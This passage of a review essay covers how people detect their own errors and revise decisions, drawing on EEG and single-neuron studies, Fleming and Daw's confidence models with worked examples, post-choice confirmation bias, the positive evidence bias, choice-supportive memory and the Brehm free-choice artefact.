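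The circuit receives no new information about the dots during this process. The uncertainty signal drives both competing populations equally, so it carries no information about which side is correct. It restarts the competition between them, and their remaining activity then helps determine the outcome. In the simulations, changes of mind occur only after slow first responses. Real participants also changed their minds after some fast ones, so the circuit does not account for every reversal even in this task. Participants were not asked about their confidence, so there is no direct evidence that they felt uncertain, and the uncertainty in this explanation is a quantity in the model.

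The two accounts would have different counterparts in a language model. A transformer has the whole question available before it generates the first token of its answer, so no part of the question can arrive late, as the last dots do. It could gain post-decision evidence only through further computation on the question and its answer. A signal that registers close competition between possible answers and makes a different answer more likely would not need such evidence.

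Two kinds of data separate the accounts in people. The first is the time between the end of the evidence and the reversal. The pipeline account can explain a reversal within a few hundred milliseconds but not a later one, and only a task that controls when the stimulus ends can distinguish the two. The second is the speed of the first response. The pipeline account is best supported in tasks with time pressure, where fast first choices precede the reversals and the last moments of motion predict them. Atiya and colleagues' account is best supported when people have seen all the evidence before they respond and then hesitate. Both mechanisms may well exist and dominate under different conditions. Atiya and colleagues suggest repeating the fixed-duration task with confidence reports, which would show whether people also feel unsure about the slow choices they later reverse.

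## How people detect their own errors without feedback

In 1966 the psychologist Patrick Rabbitt reported in *Nature* that people who press the wrong key in a fast, easy task often correct themselves at once, without being told of the mistake. In later experiments by Rabbitt and his colleagues, summarised by Yeung and Summerfield, some corrections followed the error by only 10 to 20 milliseconds. Reacting to the wrong key press would take far longer, so the correction must already have been under way when the key went down.

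Participants noticed fewer of their errors when the stimulus stayed on the screen for less time, or when the next stimulus came soon after the response. Both results suggest that people are still processing the stimulus when they respond. This idea is the same as evidence continuing to accumulate after a choice. Rabbitt compared it to a committee that decides before all its members have voted, so that later votes can reveal an early mistake.

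Correcting an error is different from knowing about it. People made fast corrections even when instructed not to. Deliberately signalling an error took longer than correcting it, was disrupted more by distracting tasks and declined more with age. People also sometimes correct an error without becoming aware of it. These differences are a problem for any model in which people detect an error when late evidence crosses a second bound, because such a model treats detection and correction as a single event.

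### Two electrical signals after an error

Much of the later research uses the Eriksen flanker task. Participants see a row of letters such as HHH or SHS and press a key for the middle letter as fast as they can. When the outer letters are assigned to the other key, people can make errors on more than 20% of trials, and they usually know when they have made one. Researchers record EEG during the task and average the voltage around the moment of the key press, separately for errors and correct responses.

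The error-related negativity (ERN) is a negative voltage over the front and centre of the scalp that starts around the time of a wrong response and peaks within about 100 milliseconds. It comes mainly from the medial frontal cortex. The error positivity (Pe) is a positive voltage further back on the head, roughly 200 to 400 milliseconds after the response. It probably comes from a wide network of parietal and prefrontal areas.

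The clearest evidence on awareness of errors comes from a task in which people have to look away from a target that suddenly appears. They often glance at it first and then correct the movement. In one such experiment, which Yeung and Summerfield describe, participants corrected all of these errors but noticed only half. The ERN was equally large for noticed and unnoticed errors, but a clear Pe appeared only for the noticed ones.

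The ERN begins at about the same time as the muscle activity that corrects the error, and its size varies with how fast and how likely the correction is. The Pe does not depend on how strong the correction is once researchers account for how often people detect their errors. Yeung and Summerfield conclude that the ERN reflects the automatic processing behind fast corrections and the Pe reflects explicit detection.

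Later evidence about the ERN is more mixed. *Neural and behavioral traces of error awareness* reports that the ERN tended to be larger for noticed errors than for unnoticed ones, and it cites similar results from tasks with eye movements, working memory and stimuli that are hard to see. The difference also depended on how confident people were when they judged their own accuracy. An ERN can still occur without awareness, but its size may be related to awareness in some tasks.

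People also seem able to become aware of an error without a normal ERN. Maier, Di Gregorio and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired rapid error monitoring but intact error signaling*, studied seven patients with damage to the rostral anterior cingulate cortex, a region at the front of the medial frontal cortex. The patients' ERN distinguished errors from correct responses poorly, yet they could still report their errors aloud. The sample is small, but experiments with healthy people support the same conclusion. *An Automatic Domain-General Error Signal Is Shared across Tasks and Predicts Confidence* compared a visual task with an auditory one and found a Pe in both, but a prominent ERN only in the visual task. The Pe is therefore the better marker of awareness, and it can occur without an ERN before it.

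An experiment with fast typists shows that a person's explicit judgment about an error can differ from the signal that controls the hands. *Neurophysiological mechanisms of error monitoring in human and non-human primates* (Fu, Sajad and colleagues) describes how experimenters secretly corrected some of the typists' errors on the screen and inserted errors into some correctly typed words. The typists accepted both kinds of altered text as their own work, but they slowed down only after errors they had really made, including those the experimenters had corrected.

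In the eye-movement task, by contrast, people adjusted their behaviour only after errors they had noticed. Typing is a highly practised skill, which may explain the difference. The typing result is still a reason to be cautious about verbal reports, because people may base them on the visible output even when a more accurate internal signal is influencing their next action.

### Neurons that respond to errors

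EEG adds together the activity of many cells, but recordings from single neurons can show whether some of them respond specifically to errors. Such recordings are sometimes possible in patients who have electrodes implanted for medical reasons. *Representations of action monitoring and cognitive control by single neurons* (Fu, 2019) reports on 29 of these patients, who did the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word and ignore its meaning. The word "green" in red ink is hard because reading is so automatic. The patients answered by pressing a button and made errors on 7.2% of trials. Feedback came one second after the button press, so any difference in neuronal activity between errors and correct responses before then had to come from the patients' own processing.

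In sessions with enough errors to analyse, 34% of the neurons in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex and 46% of those in the pre-supplementary motor area fired differently after errors during that second. Most of these error neurons fired more after an error. The difference was largest before the feedback, and the feedback did not trigger a second response. On individual trials, the error neurons in the pre-supplementary motor area began to respond about 50 milliseconds after the button press, and those in the cingulate cortex about 60 milliseconds later.

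Single neurons distinguished errors from correct responses only weakly, with an average AUROC of about 0.6 in both regions, so a reliable signal would have to combine many cells. The firing of the error neurons rose and fell with the size of the ERN recorded by electrodes inside the brain on the same trials, which links the scalp signal to particular cells. In the cingulate cortex, the strength of this relationship also predicted how much patients slowed down on the trial after an error. This evidence is correlational, but it suggests that the brain uses the signal to adjust behaviour.

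To respond to an error so early, these neurons need information about what the person has just done. Fu and colleagues propose that this information is a copy of the motor command, which the brain compares with the action it predicts to be correct. If so, the brain doesn't have to wait until it feels the finger move. Two findings from patients support the proposal. People with damage to the parts of the thalamus that could carry such a copy had no ERN and were worse at detecting errors, while a patient who had lost sensory feedback from the body had a largely normal ERN. The second finding comes from only one person, and nobody has yet tested the proposal by temporarily blocking the copy while recording from error neurons.

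### Conflict between responses

Such a comparison requires a representation of the correct action. *The Neural Basis of Error Detection* (Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen, 2004) proposes a mechanism that works without one. It monitors conflict, which occurs when two incompatible responses are active at the same time.

Suppose the row of letters is SHS, so the correct key is the one for H. At first the two outer letters drive the S response more strongly, and if the person is in a hurry, the S response may reach its threshold and cause an error. The person continues to process the letters, and the H response grows as attention settles on the middle one. For a short time just after the error, both responses are strongly active, and this conflict occurs at the time of the ERN.

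On a correct trial, most of the conflict comes before the response. The outer letters partly activate the S response before the person presses a key, but once the H response has won, further processing only strengthens it. Yeung and colleagues linked this earlier conflict to another EEG signal, the N2, and a new experiment confirmed the theory's predictions for both signals.

Conflict can be measured by multiplying the activations of the two responses, which gives zero if only one is active. Suppose activation runs from 0 to 1, and shortly after an error the wrong response is still at 0.7 while the correct one has risen to 0.6. Conflict is then 0.42. After a correct response, the activations might be 0.8 for the chosen response and 0.1 for the other, so conflict is 0.08. A monitor that reports an error whenever conflict after the response exceeds 0.2 would classify both cases correctly. In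 simulations, Yeung and colleagues found that conflict after the response was enough to detect errors reliably.

This is a simple way to detect errors, because the monitor makes no evaluation of its own and only uses the response system's activity from slightly after the choice. But the product of two activations does not indicate which response is right, so the correction has to come from the continuing competition between the responses.

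Recordings from single neurons do not support conflict as the source of the error signal. If error neurons were conflict detectors, they should also respond to difficult stimuli before a correct response. Fu found that 81% of error neurons in the cingulate cortex and 87% of those in the pre-supplementary motor area did not signal this earlier conflict, and that the overlap between error neurons and conflict neurons was no larger than expected by chance. Error neurons also responded alike to errors on easy and difficult words, although reaction times suggested different amounts of conflict. *The geometry of domain-general performance monitoring in the human medial frontal cortex* adds that neurons for errors and for conflict are intermixed in this region, so researchers using methods such as fMRI could easily mistake one signal for the other.

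Another theory attributes the ERN to a drop in dopamine, a chemical messenger whose level falls when an outcome is worse than expected. Fu and colleagues consider this unlikely, mainly because they estimate that a signal from the dopamine cells in the midbrain takes about 100 milliseconds to reach the medial frontal cortex, and error neurons are already active by then. They favour the theory that the brain compares the actual action with the predicted one. The neuron data fit this theory better than the other two, but it does not explain how the brain makes the prediction, especially in a task that people have not practised. Even if human error neurons do not compute conflict, the simulations show that a system could detect its errors by computing it.

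### Confidence and error detection on one scale

All of these accounts concern quick mistakes in easy tasks. Whether they also apply to doubt about difficult judgments depends on whether detecting an error and having low confidence differ only in degree.

In an experiment that Yeung and Summerfield review, people compared the brightness of two stimuli under time pressure and then reported whether they were right or wrong. The researchers varied the payments between blocks to make reporting an error more or less attractive. The results fitted a model in which people have a graded sense of being right or wrong and report an error when that sense passes a cut-off, which moves with the payments. The size of the Pe, but not of the ERN, tracked these reports from trial to trial. A yes-or-no report can therefore hide a graded signal, as it did for the judge in the worked example of 100 answers.

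Boldt and Yeung (2015) had participants decide which of two displays had more dots and then rate their choice on a six-point scale from certainly wrong to certainly correct. The Pe shrank steadily as confidence in the choice rose, whether or not the choice was correct, so it was largest when people were sure they had made a mistake. *Understanding neural signals of post-decisional performance monitoring*, a review, explains that a signal of pure uncertainty would instead peak in the middle of the scale, where people are guessing, and be small at both ends.

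Boldt and Yeung also trained a classifier to tell errors from correct choices using EEG recorded after the response. The same classifier predicted differences in confidence among correct choices, including small differences between high ratings. The brain activity that distinguishes errors must therefore be related to ordinary confidence.

Rausch, Zehetleitner and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive modelling reveals distinct electrophysiological markers of decision confidence and error monitoring*, reached a different conclusion. Twenty-five people judged whether stripes were horizontal or vertical. A chequered mask replaced the stripes after 17 to 133 milliseconds, and longer exposure made the judgment easier. Confidence rose with exposure after correct choices and, less steeply, after errors. The researchers argued that a brain signal of confidence should change with exposure in the same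 way. EEG activity 350 to 500 milliseconds after the stripes appeared did. Activity 250 to 350 milliseconds after the response, at the time of the Pe, was related to confidence but did not change with exposure in this way.

The two experiments differ in ways that could matter. Rausch and colleagues did not put participants under time pressure, which probably made slips of the finger rare. Their four-point confidence scale ran from "not at all" to "completely sure", and participants were to choose "not at all" both for guesses and for errors they had noticed. Boldt and Yeung's scale distinguished guesses from noticed errors. Confidence probably draws on the brain activity behind the Pe, most of all when people suspect an error, and also on earlier activity that has little to do with error detection.

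### Three models of confidence

*Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) presents a mathematical framework for both confidence and error detection. The world is in one of two equally likely states, $d=+1$ or $d=-1$, such as dots moving right or left. The person receives a noisy impression of the state, $X_{act}$, which is normally distributed around $d$ with standard deviation $\sigma_{act}$. The action $a$ is "plus" if $X_{act}$ is above zero and "minus" otherwise. Confidence is the probability that $a$ matches $d$, which the person works out from a second quantity, $X_{conf}$. The framework's three models differ in how $X_{conf}$ relates to $X_{act}$.

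In the first-order model the two are identical. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2|X_{act}|/\sigma_{act}^2}}$$

With $\sigma_{act}=1$, someone who chose "plus" has a confidence of 0.60 if their impression was 0.2 and 0.95 if it was 1.5. Confidence is lowest, at 0.5, when the impression is zero. It cannot fall further because any evidence that made "minus" more probable would also have led the person to choose "minus". A first-order observer can therefore feel unsure but can never conclude that the choice was probably wrong.

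In the post-decisional model, more evidence arrives after the action, and confidence depends on the total, $X_{conf}=X_{act}+X_{new}$. Suppose a person chose "plus" on an impression of 0.2 and then receives a new, equally reliable impression of −0.9. The total is now −0.7, and the probability that "plus" was right falls to 0.20. The model is a simple version of the continued evidence accumulation that explains quick changes of mind.

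The second-order model does not assume that the person still has access to $X_{act}$. $X_{conf}$ is a separate impression with its own noise, $\sigma_{conf}$, and the noise in the two impressions has a correlation of $\rho$. The situation resembles judging a colleague's decision. You have both looked at the same dots, you know which button your colleague pressed and roughly how reliable they are, but you can't see what they saw. Fleming and Daw propose that people evaluate their own choices in the same way:

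$$\text{confidence}=P(d=a\mid X_{conf},a)=\frac{P(X_{conf}\mid d=a)\;P(a\mid X_{conf},d=a)}{\sum_{d=\pm1}P(X_{conf}\mid d)\;P(a\mid X_{conf},d)}$$

The first factor expresses how well the person's second impression fits each state of the world. The second is the chance that the person would have taken this action in that state. For the action "plus" it is

$$P(a=+1\mid X_{conf},d)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d+\rho\,\dfrac{\sigma_{act}}{\sigma_{conf}}\,(X_{conf}-d)}{\sigma_{act}\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\right)$$

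The numerator is the best guess of $X_{act}$ given $X_{conf}$, and the denominator is the uncertainty that remains. When $\rho$ is zero, $X_{conf}$ contains no information about the noise in $X_{act}$, so the expression is how often the person chooses "plus" in each state.

### A worked case

Suppose both impressions have unit noise, and the noise is uncorrelated. The person has chosen "plus", but $X_{conf}$ is −1.5, which is $e^{3}$, or about 20, times as likely if the true state is "minus". The choice itself is evidence for "plus". People with this much noise choose "plus" 84.1% of the time when the true state is "plus" and 15.9% of the time when it is "minus", so the choice is 5.3 times as likely if the true state is "plus". Combining the two gives odds of 5.3 to 20.1 that "plus" is correct. The person's confidence in the choice is therefore 0.21, which means they have detected a probable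 error.

The action always counts as evidence. When $X_{conf}$ is zero, it gives no information about the direction, but confidence in this example is still 0.84 rather than 0.5 because the person is right 84.1% of the time. For the same reason, a slightly negative $X_{conf}$ is not enough to detect an error. It has to fall below −0.83 before "minus" becomes the more probable state.

The table shows this for 1,000 choices with unit noise, about 841 of them right and 159 wrong. A choice counts as flagged if confidence in it falls below 0.5.

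| Model | Lowest possible confidence | Errors flagged (of 159) | Right choices flagged (of 841) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Post-decisional, one new impression | close to 0 | 107 | 27 |
| Second-order, $\rho=0$ | close to 0 | 90 | 28 |
| Second-order, $\rho=0.5$ | close to 0 | 54 | 27 |

The post-decisional observer does best here because it keeps the original impression and adds a new one. The second-order observer knows which action the original impression produced, but not how strong that impression was. Correlation makes errors harder to detect, because noise that caused a wrong choice tends to distort the evaluation too. At a correlation of 1 with equal noise, $X_{conf}$ and $X_{act}$ are the same, and the model becomes first-order again. An evaluation as accurate as the original choice is therefore useless for finding errors if it makes the same mistakes.

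Fleming and Daw use "second-order" to describe the relationship between the information behind a choice and the information behind confidence in it. The two could come from parallel pathways, from the same neurons at different times, or from a noisy copy of the original signal. Fleming and Daw do not claim that the brain must have a separate monitoring region, so an anatomical finding alone could not prove or refute their account.

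### Testing the models against behaviour

In many tasks, confidence rises with the strength of the stimulus after correct choices and falls with it after errors. Researchers often look for this pattern, but it does not distinguish between the models, because Fleming and Daw's simulations produce it with all three. It therefore does not show that people are detecting some of their errors. In the first-order model, the pattern arises because a strong stimulus seldom leads to an error, and when it does, the misleading impression is usually close to zero, so confidence is low.

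A more useful prediction is that confidence should separate right from wrong choices better when people give it after acting than before, because a second-order observer treats its own action as evidence. Average confidence should also be lower after the action. A first-order model predicts neither effect unless new evidence arrives between the action and the confidence rating.

While revising their paper, Fleming and Daw found an existing experiment that could test this. Participants judged whether a word was the solution to an anagram they had studied, and rated their confidence either before or after answering. As predicted, ratings made after answering better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. They were also lower on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports two further experiments.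 In both, metacognitive efficiency (self-monitoring corrected for task performance) rose when information about the action was available, but overall confidence fell only in the second.

These results favour the second-order model but do not rule out a simpler explanation. A rating given after the answer comes later than one given before it, and people may have used the extra time to process more evidence. Ruling this out requires an experiment in which both ratings come at the same delay after the stimulus and only the action differs.

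The framework also accounts for general overconfidence. To combine $X_{conf}$ with the action correctly, people need to know how noisy the two impressions are and how strongly they are correlated. When Fleming and Daw ran simulations with slightly wrong estimates of the noise or correlation, they found systematic overconfidence and underconfidence, even though the impressions had not changed. Poor calibration may come from misjudging one's own reliability, so it does not show that the error-detection signal is weak.

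### More than two options

Fleming and Daw conclude that the simplest first-order model cannot detect errors. This follows mathematically when two options are equally likely beforehand and the person always picks the one that the evidence makes more probable. The conclusion depends on their definition of error detection, which is that the chosen action now seems less likely to succeed than some alternative. This is equivalent to confidence below 0.5 only when there are two options.

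Someone asked to name the city an actor comes from might find four candidates plausible, with probabilities of 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15. The first is the best answer, but it has a 65% chance of being wrong. A first-order system can correctly report that chance of error from the same signal that produced the answer. With $K$ options, its confidence can fall as low as $1/K$, and an open question may have very many possible answers.

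Such a system can look like a good error detector. Suppose it answers 200 questions, and its best candidate has an accurate probability of 0.9 on half of them and 0.35 on the other half. It will get 125 questions right and 75 wrong. If it labels every answer below 0.5 as probably wrong, it flags 65 of the 75 errors and 35 of the 125 right answers. Its confidence has an AUROC of 0.79, although it has never evaluated any answer a second time. Even very low confidence in wrong answers therefore does not prove that a system is second-order.

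The same system has no reason to change any of its answers, because on each of the 100 doubtful questions, every alternative is less probable than the answer it gave. If it uses the same signal again, it will give the same answer with the same low confidence. A person who re-evaluates the question and prefers a different answer must be using something that did not determine the first choice. A changed preference is therefore stronger evidence of error detection than low confidence is, and it fits Fleming and Daw's definition for any number of options.

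Coming to prefer a different answer without feedback does not by itself prove that there is a separate monitor. Evidence may have kept accumulating after the first answer, as in the post-decisional model. Or the first answer may not have been the one the system rated highest, as when a person's finger slips. Something similar can happen in a language model when the software samples from the model's probabilities instead of taking the most probable token. The original signal then already favoured a different answer, and consulting it again is enough to reveal the discrepancy. Payoffs can also separate the choice from the belief, since someone who earns more for a correct "left" than for a correct "right" may sensibly choose "left" while believing that "right" is more probable.

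To exclude these possibilities, an experimenter would have to know which answer the system rated highest when it chose, and give it no new information afterwards. The system's preference would also have to change more often after wrong answers than after right ones, because an evaluation that only adds noise can also change the preferred answer.

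## How a choice biases what people believe afterwards

Making a choice changes how people treat the options, so they do not re-evaluate the choice neutrally. Four separate effects are often all called confirmation bias. After choosing, people give less weight to new evidence, particularly if it opposes the choice. Their confidence may depend mostly on the evidence for the choice, even when they saw the evidence on both sides before choosing. Later, they remember the chosen option as better than it was, and they come to like it more. Each effect needs its own kind of experiment, and some have much better support than others.

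### New evidence after a choice

In *Decisions reduce sensitivity to subsequent information*, Bronfman and colleagues (2015) showed people sixteen two-digit numbers, one every half second, and asked for the average. Halfway through some trials, participants had to say whether the average so far was above or below 50. Halfway through the others, they only pressed the space bar. Participants were less sensitive to the second half of the numbers after making the judgment than after only pressing the space bar. In a second experiment with visual stimuli, making a choice left people less likely to revise their decision later.

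*Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence* (Talluri, Urai and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed the number data and data from a similar task with moving dots. When participants had made a judgment halfway, the first half of the evidence influenced their final estimates more than the second half. When they had only pressed a button, the second half had more influence. The total weight of the evidence and the accuracy of the estimates were about the same in both cases. But Bronfman and colleagues had reported that choosing made numerical estimates worse, so it is unclear how much the shift reduces accuracy.

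This loss of sensitivity affects all later evidence, whereas confirmation bias in the strict sense means giving agreeing evidence more weight than opposing evidence. *Confirmation Bias through Selective Overweighting of Choice-Consistent Evidence* (Talluri, Urai and colleagues, 2018) tested for this with two clouds of dots. Participants first reported whether one cloud was drifting clockwise or anticlockwise of a reference line. Then they saw a second cloud and estimated the average direction of the two. They gave the second cloud more weight when it agreed with their choice. The experimenters had varied its direction almost independently of the first, so participants had no good reason to trust it more when it agreed.

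The researchers compared this explanation with three others. The first was shared noise, in which someone briefly inclined to see all motion as clockwise chooses "clockwise" and also misjudges the second cloud, without the choice having any influence. This model fitted worse for nine of the ten participants. The second, in which agreement with the first cloud matters but agreement with the person's choice does not, also fitted worse. The third, a constant push towards the chosen side, fitted the overall estimates well, and some participants may have had such a push too. However, it could not explain why people distinguished more finely between neighbouring directions on the side they had chosen. Ten participants is a small group, but the number task, with 21 people, showed the same pattern.

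### A worked example of biased updating

The difference between these explanations is easier to see in log-odds. If a person's confidence in a choice is $p$, the log-odds are $L=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is zero at 50% confidence. Let $E$ be the strength of a new piece of evidence, positive if it supports the choice and negative if it opposes it. Then

$$L_{\text{after}} = L_{\text{before}} + w\,E, \qquad w=\begin{cases} w_{\text{agree}} & \text{if } E>0\\ w_{\text{oppose}} & \text{if } E<0\end{cases}$$

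By Bayes' rule, both weights should be 1 if $E$ is the logarithm of how many times more likely the evidence is when the choice is right than when it is wrong.

Suppose a person is 70% confident in a choice, so the log-odds are 0.85. The person then sees evidence that is four times as likely if the choice was wrong, so $E$ is −1.39. With a weight of 1, the log-odds fall to −0.54 and confidence to 37%, so the person should switch. If opposing evidence gets a weight of only 0.5, the log-odds stay positive at 0.15, confidence is 54%, and the person keeps the wrong option.

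The table compares four rules, each starting from 70% confidence and using evidence of this strength. The weights are illustrative and do not come from an experiment.

| Rule | One piece in favour | One piece against | One of each | Two pieces against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased (both weights 1) | 90% | 37% | 70% | 13% |
| All later evidence discounted (both weights 0.7) | 86% | 47% | 70% | 25% |
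| Selective weights (1.2 for, 0.5 against) | 92% | 54% | 86% | 37% |
| Constant push of 0.69 towards the choice | 95% | 54% | 82% | 23% |

Someone who discounts all later evidence equally learns slowly, but balanced evidence leaves their confidence unchanged. With selective weights, balanced evidence makes a person more confident, and their confidence reaches 98% after three pairs of supporting and opposing evidence. Two people who start with opposite opinions can therefore see the same mixed evidence and both become more certain. A constant push gives the same result as selective weights after one piece of opposing evidence, but further opposing evidence overcomes it sooner. To tell the two apart, researchers have to vary the strength of the later evidence and measure how far people's estimates move.

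In people, the general discount and the selective one seem to be connected. In their 2021 analysis, Talluri and colleagues found that participants whose sensitivity to later evidence dropped most after a choice also most favoured evidence that agreed with that choice. This relationship did not appear in simulated participants who had only the general discount, so the method of analysis had not created it.

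### The role of confidence

*Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias* (Rollwage, Loosen and colleagues, 2020) tested whether confidence strengthens the bias. People judged the direction of a cloud of dots, rated their confidence, saw a second cloud that always moved in the same direction as the first, and then made a final choice. Confidence and accuracy normally rise together, so to change confidence alone, the researchers increased both the share of dots moving in the correct direction and the share moving in the opposite direction. This raised average confidence by 2.4 percentage points and left accuracy unchanged. The more a participant's confidence rose, the more their changes of mind tended to fall, with a correlation of −0.69 across 28 people.

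High confidence could reasonably reduce changes of mind, because confident people often had stronger evidence to begin with. In a drift-diffusion model, their running total should therefore start closer to the bound for their first choice. Rollwage and colleagues found this shift in a second group of 23 people. They also found a change that stronger early evidence does not justify. Confidence altered the drift itself, so evidence accumulated faster when it supported the first choice and more slowly when it opposed it.

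In a third group, of 25 people, the researchers used magnetoencephalography (MEG) to record the weak magnetic fields that brain activity produces. They trained a classifier to predict left or right choices from activity during the first cloud, then applied it to activity during the second. If the brain was accumulating the new evidence, the classifier's output should move steadily towards the true direction. After confident choices, the output did this when the second cloud supported the choice, but hardly moved when the cloud contradicted it.

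One weakness of the design is that both clouds moved in the same direction, so only people who had made an error saw contrary evidence. Someone who tended to misperceive the motion throughout a trial might make a confident error and also respond weakly to the second cloud. The 2018 experiment by Talluri and colleagues is less open to this objection because the two directions varied separately. It did not measure confidence, though, so the two experiments make a better case together than either does alone.

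*Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex* (Park, Arazi and colleagues, 2025) found that people can take in evidence against a choice they have made and still give it less weight. Thirty people saw twelve small discs in turn and estimated the centre of the distribution that the positions came from. After six discs, they judged whether this centre lay to the left or right of a line. The next two discs had more influence on the final estimate if they agreed with this judgment. Activity in the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, carried as much information about the opposing discs as about the agreeing ones, but less of the information about the opposing discs reached the final estimate. The flat MEG signal therefore need not mean that confident people stop taking in contrary evidence.

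Information that the brain has encoded may still be available for a later correction, so Park, Arazi and colleagues think that incentives or training might reduce the bias, although they tested neither. They also found a weaker bias when people made no choice and instead received a hint that was right 75% of the time. Adopting a belief is apparently enough to make people weigh evidence selectively, and making the choice themselves strengthens the effect.

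Outside the laboratory, people also decide which evidence to look at. *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs* (2022) reports that, after a first choice, people gathered more information about the option they had picked, especially when they were confident. They were then more likely to keep a wrong choice. The effect disappeared when the experimenter controlled what they saw. This seems to conflict with the experiments above, in which people were still biased even though they could not choose what to look at. The tasks differ in many ways, and selective looking and selective weighing may separately make people stick to their choices.

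### Confidence that neglects the evidence against a choice

A bias can also arise when all the evidence is available before the choice. Suppose an image shows a faint face and a fainter house, and the task is to say which is stronger. In one image the face has a strength of 3 and the house 1, and in another the strengths are 6 and 4. The difference is 2 in both, so if the noise is also the same, people should answer equally well and be equally confident. In experiments of this kind, they tend to be more confident about the second image, which has more evidence for the answer they give. This is called the positive evidence bias, and it is why adding dots moving in both directions raised confidence in the experiment by Rollwage and colleagues.

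Peters, Thesen and colleagues (2017), in *Perceptual confidence neglects decision-incongruent evidence in the brain*, looked for the neural basis of this bias. They recorded electrical activity across the cortex while people judged whether a picture showed a face or a house, and trained a classifier to estimate the evidence for each from the recordings. The difference between the two estimates predicted people's decisions better than the evidence for the chosen option alone. But adding the evidence against the choice did not significantly improve predictions of their confidence. This suggested that the brain uses the opposing evidence to make a choice, then ignores it when judging confidence in that choice.

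In *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*, Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues (2023) offer a different interpretation. They trained neural networks to classify handwritten digits or small photographs of objects, and to predict the probability that each classification was correct. The networks developed the positive evidence bias even though nothing in the training rewarded them for neglecting opposing evidence. Networks that learned from reward to judge orientation also developed the bias.

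The bias came from the networks' training images, which varied in both contrast and visual noise. A high-contrast image is usually easy to classify, so strong evidence for an answer is a good sign that it is right. When the researchers varied only the contrast during training, the bias grew from 0.05 to 0.27 on a confidence scale from 0 to 1. When they varied only the noise, it reversed. It disappeared when they kept the ratio of contrast to noise constant, as it is in the experiments that reveal the bias. The networks had learned a rule that was sensible for their training images, but the pattern it relied on did not hold in the test images.

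Webb and colleagues also repeated the analysis by Peters and colleagues on their networks. When they decoded evidence from all layers at once, confidence again seemed to neglect the opposing side. When they decoded it only from the layer just before the output, the difference in opposing evidence helped predict both the decision and the confidence. A whole-brain recording could mislead researchers in the same way, by mixing early visual signals with the signal that the decision uses. However, the researchers adjusted the contrast and noise of their training images artificially, so the results show that such a bias can be rational, but not that people acquired theirs from the images they see in daily life.

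There may be an even simpler reason for the bias. Kozyra, O'Neill and Fleming (2026) point out in *Confidence Is Detection-Like in High-Dimensional Spaces* that ideal Bayesian confidence depends more on supporting evidence when a person considers many possible answers. Suppose the evidence gives ten answers weights of $e^3$ for the chosen one, $e^1$ for its closest rival and 1 for each of the other eight. The probability of the chosen answer is its weight divided by the total, or 65%. Multiplying the chosen answer's weight by $e$ raises its log-odds by 1. Multiplying the rival's weight by $e$ lowers them by only 0.36, because the other eight answers also count against the chosen one and their weights haven't changed. With two answers, the changes would be equal in size. An experimenter who assumes that a participant is considering only two possibilities could mistake this asymmetry for a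 bias.

Other researchers doubt that people generally neglect opposing evidence. *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks* notes that early studies compared few alternative models, and that the positive evidence model usually ranks poorly when researchers compare more of them. In *How disconfirmatory evidence shapes confidence in decision-making*, Boldt, Sun and Desender (2025) found the opposite pattern when they reanalysed nine datasets with 176 people who judged the average colour of eight shapes. When rating their confidence, these people relied too much on shapes that conflicted with their choice. Neglect of opposing evidence therefore seems to depend on the task, so finding it in one experiment is weak evidence of a general defect in human confidence.

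### Memory for past choices

Once people can no longer see the evidence, they have to rely on memory, which a choice can also distort. In *Misremembrance of options past* (2000), Mather, Shafir and Johnson had people choose between pairs of options, such as two job candidates. Each option came with a list of good and bad features. Later, participants saw a list of features, some of them new, and said which option each had belonged to, if either. They showed a choice-supportive bias in memory, tending to attribute good features to the option they had chosen and bad ones to the option they had rejected.

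Mather and colleagues explain this bias through source monitoring, the process by which people work out where a memory came from. Someone who chose Anna for a job may remember that one candidate spoke good French but not which one. They naturally infer that it was probably Anna, because they chose her. This inference is often reasonable, since people tend to choose the option with better features, but its result feels like a memory. If they then use that memory to judge whether Anna was the right choice, they are relying on evidence that they inferred from the choice itself.

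If this explanation is right, the bias should favour the option people think they chose. Henkel and Mather confirmed this in *Memory attributions for choices* (2007). Some participants misremembered which option they had picked, and their memories favoured that option over their actual choice. The same happened when the experimenters misled people about their earlier choices. Believing they chose an option is therefore enough to make people remember it more favourably. The finding also counts against the idea that the bias comes entirely from paying more attention to the chosen option while choosing, because that attention would have gone to the option people actually chose.

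### Preference change and a statistical artefact

People may also come to like an option more because they chose it. The psychologist Jack Brehm reported the classic experiment in *Postdecision changes in the desirability of alternatives* (1956). Women students rated eight products, including a toaster and a portable radio, and then chose one of two as a gift. When they rated the products again, they gave the chosen one a higher rating than before and the rejected one a lower rating. This spread was larger when the two products had started with similar ratings.

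The usual explanation was cognitive dissonance, the theory that people feel discomfort when their beliefs conflict with their actions. Rejecting an attractive radio is uncomfortable, and deciding that the radio was not so good relieves the discomfort. For half a century, many experiments using Brehm's design seemed to confirm the effect.

In *How choice affects and reflects preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen showed that the design would produce a spread even if nobody's preferences changed. A rating is a noisy measure of how much someone likes a thing, and the choice adds information about how much they like it. If someone gives two posters the same first rating and then picks one, they probably liked that one better all along.

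Suppose two posters both get a first rating of 5. Because ratings are imprecise, the person's true liking for each is equally likely to be 4, 5 or 6. The person picks whichever they truly like more, or picks at random if they like them equally. The second rating is noisy too, but its errors average out to zero. The nine equally likely combinations fall into three groups:

| True likings of the two posters | Combinations out of nine | Average spread at the second rating |
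|---|---|---|
| Equal | 3 | 0 |
| One point apart | 4 | 1 |
| Two points apart | 2 | 2 |

The average spread is (3×0 + 4×1 + 2×2)/9, or 0.89 points, although the person's liking for the posters never changed. The spread is largest in hard choices between items with similar ratings, which is also where Brehm found it, because similar ratings don't show which item the person prefers.

The remedy is a control group that rates everything twice before choosing. The choice comes too late to affect either rating, so any spread in this group must be an artefact. In the example, the control group would also show a spread of 0.89, and a real effect would have to exceed that. Chen and Risen ran such a group and found a spread.

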